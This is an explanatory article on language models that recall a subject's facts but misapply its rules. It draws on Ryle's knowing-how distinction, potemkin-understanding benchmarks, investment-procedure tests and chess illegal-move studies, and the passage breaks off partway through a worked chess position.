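# Language models that know a subject's facts but get its rules wrong

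## Knowing facts and knowing rules

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They can recall a great deal about a subject such as chess, tax law or a card game and still get its rules wrong, sometimes within a single conversation.

In chess, for example, a chatbot can usually name the common openings or list the world champions correctly. A blog post, kuber.studio's *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, describes a game between two chatbots that the YouTube channel GothamChess covered. ChatGPT began with 1. c4, the English Opening, and DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, gave a normal reply. DeepSeek later moved its queen to d6, where ChatGPT could have captured it without losing anything in return, but ChatGPT continued developing its other pieces. A few moves later the game broke down into illegal moves. Overlooking the queen was a bad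 mistake but a legal one, whereas even weak players seldom make illegal moves once they have learned how the pieces move. A single game does not show how often chatbots fail in this way.

Naming the English Opening in chess is factual recall, which means producing a particular piece of information, such as a date, a name, the text on a playing card, or the moves of a known opening. A rule is a general statement that applies to many cases, including ones nobody has seen before. For example, the rule that bishops move diagonally applies to every bishop move in every game. Procedural understanding is the ability to apply a rule correctly, step by step, to new cases. The cases must be new because a program can reproduce the first ten moves of a famous opening, all of them legal, from memory without applying any rule.

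### Knowing that and knowing how

A related and much older distinction is between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) used it to argue against the view that acting intelligently means first considering the right propositions and then carrying them out. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play stupidly. Learning which maxim suits which position would not be enough, because he would have to apply that knowledge too, and he could apply it badly. The same problem would arise with every further truth he learned.

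Ryle gave the argument a second form, borrowed from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands a set of premises and a conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still does not see the connection. The pupil lacks the ability to infer one truth from others, and no extra truth will supply it. Ryle concluded that "knowing a rule is knowing how," and that the knowledge shows in what a person does with the rule.

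The dull player in that lecture at least makes legal moves. *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) has an example closer to the chatbots' failure, in which a boy learning chess memorizes the rules and can recite them. If that is all he can do, nobody would say that he knows how to play. Later he follows the rules without thinking about them and protests when his opponent breaks one, but by then he may no longer be able to state them. Another boy might learn the game by watching, without ever hearing a rule. Either ability can therefore exist without the other, so a test of whether someone can state the rules is a poor substitute for a test of whether they can follow them, and vice versa.

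Facts and rules differ in how many cases they cover, whereas Ryle's distinction between knowing that and knowing how concerns what someone can do with the content. A person or a program can therefore know the rule "a bishop moves along diagonals" only as a sentence to recite, like a champion's birthplace, without knowing how to apply it. Ryle considered the proposal that know-how is just knowledge of general truths of the form "whenever so and so, then such and such". He replied that a man might accept any set of these and still not know how to cook or drive a car.

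Knowing a fact can also involve being able to use it. Someone may recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a memorised list but be unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a neighbouring village. Ryle called this museum-possession of knowledge, as opposed to workshop-possession. Factual recall, as defined above, requires only museum-possession.

Research on language models has sometimes treated the two distinctions as one. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) used Ryle's terms in an experiment on 13 sets of test questions. They had GPT-4 split the reasoning behind each answer into "declarative" hints (separate facts) and "procedural" hints (general plans without the particulars). They then added one type of hint to the question and measured how far the error rate fell. Facts helped more than plans on most of the sets. Plans helped more only on two sets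 of elementary arithmetic and one of commonsense questions. On harder mathematics, plans helped comparatively little, and Li and colleagues suspected that the models could not use them. The models tested, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date, but the design is still instructive because a "procedural" hint of this kind is a piece of text, which a model can read and repeat but fail to carry out.

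Philosophers still dispute whether knowing how to do something is a special case of knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys the arguments. Intellectualists, who hold that it is, answer Ryle's regress by denying that people must contemplate a truth before they use it. For example, someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without formulating the proposition that turning it opens the door. Intellectualists have more difficulty explaining the non-swimmer whose instructor points at a swimmer and truly says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She now knows a truth about how to swim but still can't swim. Many intellectualists reply that she does not yet grasp this truth in a practical way, or under a "practical mode of presentation", a notion critics find obscure or question-begging. A model can be tested without settling this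 dispute, because both sides must account for learners who can repeat a correct instruction but cannot carry it out.

Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, cautions that, as she reads Ryle, "knowing how" and "knowing that" do not name two states inside the knower. Ryle gave the phrases a technical sense for his argument, but in ordinary English both can describe the same training. When her puppy has learned to sit on command, it knows that it should sit and knows how to sit when told. On this reading, without claiming anything about what goes on inside a model, we can say that it recites a rule but does not follow it.

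### Four ways to get a rule wrong

Castling is the only chess move in which a player moves the king and a rook together. Among other conditions, the king may not be in check or cross a square that an enemy piece attacks. A model gives a **misstated rule** when it is asked for a rule and states it incorrectly. For example, it might answer that a king may castle to get out of check.

A **misapplied rule** is one that the model states correctly but breaks in a particular case. In chess, for example, a model can list the conditions for castling correctly and two moves later castle across a square that a bishop attacks. The same error can occur outside games. *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) tests whether models can follow the decision procedures of well-known investors. In the paper's reconstruction of Warren Buffett's checklist, the first step is to decide whether a company falls within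 his "circle of competence", the businesses he understands well enough to judge. Drug companies fall outside it, so they are rejected at this step. A model that goes on to weigh a drug company's price against its earnings has broken the procedure, even if the rest of its analysis is sensible. It has misapplied the rule rather than misstated it if, when asked, it says that a company that fails the first step must be rejected immediately.

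Fluent writing can hide a fault like this. In a preliminary run without reference documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 on the benchmark's composite measure for reconstructing such procedures. When Chen and Qu scored the individual steps, the leading models scored about 0.77. They regard the numbers as upper bounds because the same judge did not grade every model, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if good prose raises the composite score.

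An **inconsistent rule** is one about which a model gives contradictory answers when the question or its wording changes. For example, chess has a special pawn capture, *en passant*, which a player must make immediately or not at all. A model with an inconsistent grasp of this rule answers yes both when asked whether the capture must be made at once and when asked whether a player may save it for a later turn. The second answer is wrong, but someone who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model knew the rule.

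In the fourth failure, **lost state tracking**, the model has the rule right but no longer has an accurate record of the current situation, such as where each chess piece stands. For example, it may propose moving a bishop along an open diagonal, as bishops do, even though its opponent captured that bishop eight moves ago.

From outside, the last three failures can all look like the same illegal move. Separate questions tell them apart.

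| Failure | Test | Telling result |
|---|---|---|
| Misstated rule | Ask for the rule in general terms, more than once, and compare the answer with the rulebook | The same wrong version comes back |
| Inconsistent rule | Put the same point in several wordings and compare the answers with one another | The answers conflict |
| Misapplied rule | Ask for the rule, then set a new case with the full situation written out | The statement is right and the decision is wrong |
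| Lost state tracking | Ask for the current situation, then supply a correct record and repeat the question | The model's own record is wrong, and the error disappears with the correct one |

Giving a model the correct record of the situation is the main way to tell whether it misapplied a rule or lost track of the state. A list of the legal moves would not serve this purpose, because a program can pick a move from the list without tracking the pieces or applying the rules for how they move.

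The cases also have to vary. Ryle pointed out that a boy who has never heard the rules might make a permitted knight move by accident. A soldier might likewise hit the bull's eye by luck, and Ryle's way to find out was to see what happens when the wind strengthens, the range alters and the target moves. Someone testing a model on chess rules can similarly change the position, and can avoid openings the model might have memorised. A model that misstates a rule needs this test too, because it could still follow the rule in play, like the boy who has forgotten how to explain the game.

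### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, they collect an enormous amount of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict each token from the ones before it. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the token that does come next. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training adjusts the numbers little by little to lower the average penalty.

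During training, a network's penalty falls when it gives a high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", or to the move that a player actually made in the record of a chess game. The penalty doesn't distinguish facts from rules, and no term in it requires the network's sentences about bishops to agree with the bishop moves it produces. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. The pick is usually partly random, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

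Post-training is further training that turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers train the network on sample answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They also give it problems whose answers a computer can check, many in mathematics and programming, and adjust the network to make successful attempts more likely. Some researchers reward the separate steps of a solution as well as its result, and Chen and Qu propose this for investment checklists.

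Many recent models write intermediate text before they answer, and a reasoning effort setting controls how much. At a high setting, a model has room to write out the position, state the rule and check a proposed move against it. At the lowest settings, it may answer almost directly. A result about rules is hard to interpret without knowing the setting, since a failure at low effort may vanish at high effort. Instructions in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Chen and Qu told models to take the steps of an investor's checklist in order and say at each one whether it ended the analysis, scores on reconstructing the checklist rose by 8 to 14 points. The trial was tiny (n = 3), and they make a claim only about the direction of the effect, not its size.

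In a person, knowing many facts about a subject is good evidence of knowing its rules, because of how people learn the facts. Chess players ordinarily learn how the pieces move before they study openings, and a string of opening moves is much harder to remember if the moves seem arbitrary. So a person who can play through twenty openings from memory has almost certainly played chess, though someone who can list the champions may have memorized them for a quiz. Ryle thought that recitation alone was not enough to show that someone knows the rules. When a drunkard makes one brilliant chess move, spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, or if he could not explain the move afterwards. In Ryle's view, a modest and varied set of performances usually settles the question. Knowing facts is good evidence in people largely because those who know the facts can usually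 also follow the rules and explain their moves.

A language model learns from biographies of champions, opening manuals, rulebooks and game records all mixed together, and nothing makes it learn the rules first. Chen and Qu argue that training on text cannot provide the practice that, in the psychologist John Anderson's theory, people need to turn stated knowledge into skill. This conclusion seems hasty. Game records also show the rules in use, and a network that had extracted the rules could predict unfamiliar games better than one that had only memorised old ones. Post-training on problems with checkable answers is also practice in a fairly plain sense. How much either helps a model in a given subject has to be measured. Until it is, a high mark on an exam written for people is hard to interpret, because a few questions can test understanding of a whole concept only if the candidate makes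 the kinds of mistakes people make.

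## Defining a concept and using it

An exam contains only a small sample of the questions an examiner could ask about a subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a sample is enough to show that a candidate understands a concept. They then measured how often language models define a concept correctly but fail to use it. They treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting cases. The rules for a haiku, for example, sort poems into haikus and other poems.

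### When a few questions are enough

The set *X* contains every string of text that bears on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* from *X* to {0, 1} that assigns 1 to the strings that are valid under that reading and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, *c*, is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people can have, and *M* is the set that language models can have. Every member of *H* apart from *c* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

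No examiner can check that a candidate's *f* matches *c* on all of *X*, but in practice examiners don't have to, because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a smallest set of strings *S* that rules out every human misunderstanding. Formally, if *f* belongs to *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

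Suppose people misread "haiku" in only two ways, as a 5-8-5 poem or as any poem of three lines. A single question, whether a given 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, is then a keystone, because both kinds of mistaken reader say yes and only someone with the correct interpretation says no. A language model might instead accept any three-line poem whose last two lines have 7 and 5 syllables. It would reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass this one-question exam, but it would also accept a 4-7-5 poem. The exam misses this misreading because no person in the example has it.

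Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the false fronts of Potemkin villages. A model has it when its *f* matches *c* on every string in a keystone but differs from *c* elsewhere. Each string on which they differ, such as the 4-7-5 poem, is a potemkin.

Keystones are therefore a valid test for models if *M* = *H*, that is, if models can misunderstand a concept in exactly the ways people can. They are also valid if every misunderstanding a model can have is one a person can have too, or if the keystone happens to catch the misunderstandings that only models have. Nobody has a list of either set, so an examiner can't confirm any of these conditions in advance. But an examiner can look for potemkins, and finding even one shows that the keystone is not a valid test for that model.

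An exam that fails in this way still has some use, because a model that gets 95% of one random sample of exam questions right should get about 95% of another sample from the same pool. But we can no longer infer from the score that the model can do other things that require the concept, and those abilities are usually why people care about the score.

### A triangle with sides 7, 2 and 4

One of the paper's examples concerns the triangle inequality, the rule that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. Asked for the theorem, GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, answered: "The sum of two sides must exceed the third side." Mancoridis and colleagues then asked it for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, and it answered 4.

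Call the missing side *x*. The rule has to hold for every pair of sides:

- 7 + 2 > *x*, so *x* must be less than 9.
- *x* + 2 > 7, so *x* must be more than 5.
- *x* + 7 > 2, which is true of any length.

GPT-4o stated the triangle inequality but misapplied it when it gave 4 as the missing side. The two shorter sides, 2 and 4, add up to only 6, so they cannot span the side of 7. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

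However, a person could make this particular mistake. GPT-4o's wording leaves out "any", and a length of 4 passes the check for the two sides it was given, since 7 + 2 is more than 4. A hurried student who checked only that sum would give the same answer. The prompt also told GPT-4o to provide only a single number, so it could not write out the other checks.

Two examples from poetry are harder to explain in this way. GPT-4o correctly described an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to end a third line with a word that rhymes with "out", it chose "soft", which resembles the endings of the other two lines, "frost" and "lost". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no. GPT-4o also gave the correct 5-7-5 syllable pattern for a haiku, but when it had to complete a first line that ended in "man", it added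 only one syllable, "Old", instead of the four needed.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

To measure how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, around 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme. Nine came from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The seven models were Llama 3.3 (70B), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL (72B). All date from 2024 or early 2025, and only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers.

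Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. A correct definition served as the keystone. The model then had to use the concept in three kinds of task.

In the classifying task, the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the correct answer.

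In the generating task, the model had to write an instance of a concept that met given requirements. For example, it might have to write a literary piece about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or a three-by-three game theory payoff table with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the editing task, the model had to complete or change an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

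The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives their failure rates on concepts that they had defined correctly.

| Model | Classifying, potemkin rate | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, potemkin rate | Editing, potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
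| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For generating and editing, the potemkin rate is an ordinary error rate, so 0.40 means 40% of the attempts failed. Classifying is a yes-or-no task, in which random guessing would be wrong half the time. The researchers therefore doubled the error rate for classifying, so that random guessing would score 1. The rate of 0.55 means the models misclassified a little over 27% of the examples.

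The doubling makes the errors look larger to anyone who takes 0.55 for the share of wrong answers, but it gives a rough estimate of how often the models guessed. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest. It then gets (1 − *k*)/2 of them wrong, and doubling this gives 1 − *k*, the fraction on which it guessed. On that assumption, a rate of 0.55 means the models guessed on more than half the questions. Real models' answers don't divide so neatly into known and guessed, so the raw rate is safer to quote.

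The classifying rates also varied widely between subjects, which the overall figures don't show. The average for the seven models was about 0.42 in game theory, 0.55 for literary techniques and 0.69 for psychological biases. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.18 in game theory (a raw error rate of 9%) but 0.82 for the biases. Calculation can settle whether a strategy is strictly dominant, but it takes judgement to decide whether a Reddit post shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. A model that disagrees with two psychologists out of three may still have understood the definition. The errors in game theory are therefore better evidence of a gap between stating a rule and applying it, and the gap in classifying was smaller there.

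The order was reversed in the generating task. On average, the models failed about 71% of the game theory prompts and 16% of those about biases. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory prompt whose concept they had defined correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the prompts about biases. Each model made only one attempt per concept, so a game theory score is based on at most nine attempts. The prompts also set demanding extra conditions. A model could presumably construct a correct example of a concept and still fail because it repeated a number in a table where every number had to be different.

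Reasoning before answering did not remove the problem. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, did better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying but worse at editing, where it failed 52% of the time, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3.

### The missing human scores

The framework depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept correctly can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test this assumption. No group of people defined the 32 concepts and then did the same classifying, generating and editing tasks, so there is no human error rate to compare with the models' 40%.

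The researchers consider the objection that their tasks might be too hard for people as well. They reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, such as giving "Old man" as the first line of a haiku. That example is fair, but they selected the examples for this purpose. The examples therefore show that some of the errors are unlike human ones, but not what proportion are.

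People can also learn definitions they can't apply, as Ryle's boy did with the rules of chess and as students who memorise for an exam often do. If this is common, a correct definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept but misuses it may be failing the way people do. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this, granting that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we had seen the student apply it a few times.

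The researchers responded with a simulation that used stricter keystones. To pass, a model had to define the concept correctly and also classify up to four examples correctly. The researchers then tested it on ten further questions about the concept. The stricter keystones brought only modest improvements, which suggests that the original result was not simply due to an exam that was too easy. But if a model had to get all ten questions right, the standard was severe, because a model that is right 95% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

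The benchmark therefore supports the narrower of the paper's two claims, that these seven models often misused concepts they could define. The odder examples make it likely that they did so much more often than people who can give the same definitions, but this was not measured.

### Contradicting itself and grading itself

A model that misuses a concept might have a single mistaken interpretation of it, like a person who always writes haikus with 5-8-5 syllables. Or it might have no stable interpretation, and follow one version of the rule when it writes an example and another when it judges one.

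Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this by having models judge their own examples. They used the same seven models plus two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. Each model wrote five instances and five non-instances of every concept. They then showed the model each of its examples in a separate query and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of examples that the model judged differently from how it had written them, doubled as before so that 1 means chance.

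GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it contradicted itself on 32% of its examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61. At the low end, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini scored 0.03, which means they contradicted themselves on at most about 2% of examples. The overall score was 0.22.

The researchers conclude that the failures on their benchmark reflect incoherence and not just mistaken interpretations. This is plausible for GPT-4o but much less so for DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever contradicted itself but failed over half the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rates of the seven models at generating and editing, but one of the highest incoherence scores. The incoherence test measures whether a model agrees with itself, not whether it is correct, so a model that wrote only 5-8-5 haikus and approved them all would get a perfect score of 0.

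A second automated test does not rely on the 32 concepts. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The test continues only if the answer is correct.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. The model rewrites each answer to include a subtle error.
4. The model grades the answers. It should approve the originals and reject the altered ones.

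Every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin, and the researchers again doubled the error rate. The doubled rate was 0.62 overall, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected. By model, it ranged from 0.36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but then wrongly graded this answer as incorrect. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, the two people in the question, are third cousins.

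Mancoridis and colleagues regard 0.62 as a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. A model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right, as Claude's was. A model that approves its own wrong answer also misunderstood the concept, but the test misses this error, so the true rate can only be higher.

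Unexpected grades can have causes other than misunderstanding the concept, contrary to what this argument assumes. A model told to introduce an error into an answer might fail to do so, perhaps because it only reworded the answer. The right grade is then "correct", but the test counts it as a potemkin. An arithmetic mistake would also count as one, even if the concept had nothing to do with arithmetic. Using a model to write the questions, alter the answers and grade them adds further errors, so 0.62 is not a reliable lower bound for misunderstanding.

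This also helps explain why o3-mini did so well on the first test and badly on the second, where its rate was 0.66. To avoid incoherence on the first test, it only had to recognise a short example it had written for a given concept, and any consistent interpretation of the concept would do. On the second, it had to complete several steps without a mistake, on questions from a much wider range of subjects. The grading prompt also required the model to approve an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was correct.

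With equal numbers of original and altered answers, the doubled error rate is the share of originals that the model rejects plus the share of altered answers that it approves. o3-mini's published total of 0.66 could therefore come from approving all the originals and missing about two-thirds of the planted errors, or from rejecting a third of the originals and missing a third of the errors. The first pattern would suggest that the model grades leniently or that the errors were too subtle, and the second that it is more generally unreliable.

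### Two studies from 2026

A limited search found no repeat of the potemkin tests on the leading models of 2026, but two studies from that year look for a similar gap using different tasks and newer models.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) used a model of competition that the economist Harold Hotelling published in 1929. Two shops choose where to locate and then what to charge, and each customer buys wherever the price plus the cost of the trip is lowest. If the cost of a trip rises with the square of the distance, the shops do best to locate as far apart as possible, though one might expect both to move towards the customers in the middle. To find its best location, a shop has to work backwards from the prices that would follow each choice.

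The study compared two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and the reasoning model GPT-5-mini. Each model answered eight questions in five styles of prompt, with three wordings and three repetitions, for a total of 720 responses. GPT-5.2 graded them all. On three of the questions, it also recorded separately whether a response identified the right principle and whether it carried the principle out correctly. Those questions gave 27 responses for each model and style of prompt, and the counts here are converted from the published percentages. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 8 of the 27 responses and carried it out correctly in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 10 and carried it out correctly in 5.

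One style of prompt told the models to state the principles, then make predictions, and only then decide. Singh overstates the effect in reporting that this completely closed the gap for GPT-5-mini. Seven responses identified the principle and seven carried it out, but the totals matched partly because fewer responses identified the principle than before, and only two more carried it out than before. The paper's table still lists a gap of 14.8%, or 4 of 27 responses. The equal totals are consistent with that gap if four responses identified the principle but failed to carry it out, while four others got the execution right but the principle wrong.

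These models also differ from the ones that could define 94% of the concepts, because they failed to identify the right principle in most of their responses. Much of their trouble was therefore with knowing the rule. The study tested only two models from one company on a single economic problem, so it provides little evidence about other subjects.

InvestPhilBench, Chen and Qu's test of famous investors' decision procedures, covers larger models. In its main run, four models answered 188 questions without reference documents. On the composite measure, all four scored slightly higher, by 1.6 to 4 points, on questions that required a whole procedure than on questions about how an investor applies a single principle. In an earlier pilot study, older models had scored 16 points lower on the whole-procedure questions.

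The gap reappeared when Chen and Qu graded each step, and it was widest when a model had to apply a procedure to a new scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a composite score of 0.95 on the scenario questions (n = 16) but a step-by-step score of 0.57 (n = 12). GPT-5.5 scored 0.81 and 0.60. The models generally named the right steps but lost marks by misjudging whether a step should end the analysis and by leaving out some of its conditions. The two scores use different marking schemes, so the difference between them is not an error rate.

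A small pilot also tested two unnamed, inexpensive models on ten questions, four of them about procedures, with and without the investor's documented method in the prompt. On those four, the method raised one model's composite score from 0.59 to 0.78 and the other's from 0.77 to 0.81. Four questions are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that missing knowledge accounts for part of the shortfall, and that some of the shortfall remains even when the prompt includes the method.

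Unlike the potemkin benchmark, neither study selects the cases where a model stated the rule correctly and then counts its failures on new cases. A proper replication would do this with current models and give people the same tasks. The results would be easier to interpret in a subject where the answer key does not depend on a vote among experts.

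## Chess: known openings and illegal moves

The rules of chess are the same in every position, and free software can instantly check whether a move is legal. Chess also has a huge stock of recorded facts. Players have analysed the common openings for centuries, so the main ones probably appear many times in a model's training text. But games soon reach unfamiliar positions, because people have written about only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^43 possible ones. A tester can therefore give a model less and less familiar positions and see whether it still plays legal moves.

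### Familiar, near-familiar and random positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave language models 1,500 positions and asked for the best move in each. To find out where known positions end, they first simulated 50 games in which both sides chose among a chess engine's top three moves, then looked up each position in the Lichess Masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games by strong players. After about move nine, the simulated games reached positions that were not in the database.

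The researchers then built three sets of 500 positions:

- **Familiar:** They searched outward from the starting position and kept the first 500 positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in the database. All of these belong to well-known openings.
- **Near-familiar:** They made ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and discarded any result that was in the database. These positions look like strange openings, with nearly all the pieces still on the board.
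- **Random:** They put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They rejected impossible positions and those in which the game was already over. Most of the rest could hardly arise in a real game.

Each model received the position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the board's contents row by row. It had to return a move and a justification of no more than three sentences. The prompt warned that an illegal move would count as a failed attempt.

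The table gives the percentage of positions in which each model proposed an illegal move.

| Model and reasoning effort | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023), no reasoning | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024), no reasoning | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5 (2025), minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5 (2025), moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025), lowest setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
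| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), lowest setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and a target square, such as e2e4, while the Gemini and Claude figures are for standard chess notation. GPT-5 at minimal effort did somewhat worse in standard notation, where at least 70% of its moves on random positions were illegal. Small differences between companies' models therefore mean little, but every model did worst on the random positions.

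In one published example, from a very common opening called the Ruy López, GPT-3.5 tried to move Black's queen to c8, where Black's own bishop still stood. In another, from the random positions, White's king was in check, meaning an enemy piece was attacking it. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured with a knight, but both moves were illegal because they left the king in check. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made a legal but very bad move.

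Moderate reasoning effort eliminated GPT-5's illegal moves on near-familiar positions and cut them by about four-fifths on random ones. The model also wrote more as positions became less familiar, averaging about 3,400 tokens on familiar positions and 17,000 on random ones. Pleiss and colleagues found that each extra thousand tokens improved the quality of play proportionally less on the less familiar positions. They suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has memorised. The legality results fit this explanation badly. GPT-5 is unlikely to have seen positions reached by ten random moves a side, yet its illegal-move rate on them fell from 21% to zero.

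The researchers also report that progress between GPT generations is slowing, but this comparison uses GPT-5 at minimal effort. Averaged over the three sets, the rate of illegal moves fell from 36.7% for GPT-4o to 29.7% for GPT-5 at minimal effort, and to 4.1% at moderate effort.

Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in the study, came out in February 2026. The researchers ran it and Gemini 3 Flash only at their lowest reasoning settings, and ran no model at its highest. The rates of 72.0% and 51.6% are therefore a poor guide to how well the same models, or later ones, can do with time to reason.

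### Cut-off answers, checks and human players

Claude's 72.0% also overstates how often it broke the rules, because Pleiss and colleagues counted an answer as illegal if they could not extract a valid move from it. This hardly affected the other models, but 14.4% of Claude's answers were unreadable. Most of these had hit a 1,024-token limit, which the researchers set because Anthropic's interface requires one. On 200 of the 500 random positions, Claude reasoned in prose instead of returning only a short structured answer as instructed, and ran out of space.

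Excluding cut-off answers, Claude's failure rate on random positions is 54.3% (n = 300). More than half of the 360 failures behind the 72.0% rate were cut-off answers. The lower rate isn't a reliable estimate either, because Claude may have reasoned longest, and so been cut off, on the positions it found hardest.

A second problem is check. A player in check must deal with it immediately, and any move that doesn't is illegal. Because the researchers scattered the pieces, the side to move was in check in 270 of the 500 random positions, compared with 17 of the near-familiar positions and 2 of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on the random set came in those 270 positions. GPT-5's remaining errors at moderate effort almost all involved this rule. It made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and 0.9% of those without one.

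This makes good results on familiar positions less impressive. A model that didn't know how to respond to check could have scored almost perfectly on them, since it would have needed the rule only twice. In Mancoridis and colleagues' terms, the familiar positions fall far short of a keystone for the rules of chess.

But check does not explain the whole pattern. When the researchers left out positions with a check, GPT-4o's rate still rose from 32.7% on near-familiar positions to 51.7% on random ones, and the other models' rates rose too. The random positions also have fewer pieces and unusual FEN strings, which a model may split into unfamiliar tokens. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the study therefore can't show how much of the increase is due to unfamiliarity itself.

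They argue that a person who has learned the rules should play more slowly in a strange position but make no more illegal moves. This is plausible, but they did not test any people on the positions. Their evidence is an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023), who asked experts and novices to spot double checks, in which two pieces attack the king at once. Error rates stayed below 1% whether the pieces appeared as the usual symbols or as letters.

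That experiment changed how the pieces looked, whereas the models faced strange arrangements of pieces. The models also had to come up with a move from only a line of text. People playing from a FEN string without a board would probably make some illegal moves too.

### A legality check by hand

One of the positions in Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, shows how many steps a legal move can take. It is Black's turn, and the pieces stand as follows:

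`2Q3k1/5p1p/6p1/3P4/P7/6q1/1r6/5R1K`

The string lists the rows of the board from row 8 at the top to row 1 at the bottom, with a slash between rows. Each row runs from column a to column h. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and a digit is a run of empty squares. To find a legal move, a player can go through these steps:

1. **Reconstruct the board.** Row 8 has two empty squares, a white queen on c8, three more empty squares, the black king on g8 and a last empty square. The other rows give Black a queen on g3, a rook on b2 and pawns on f7, g6 and h7. White also has a king on h1, a rook on f1 and pawns on a4 and d5.
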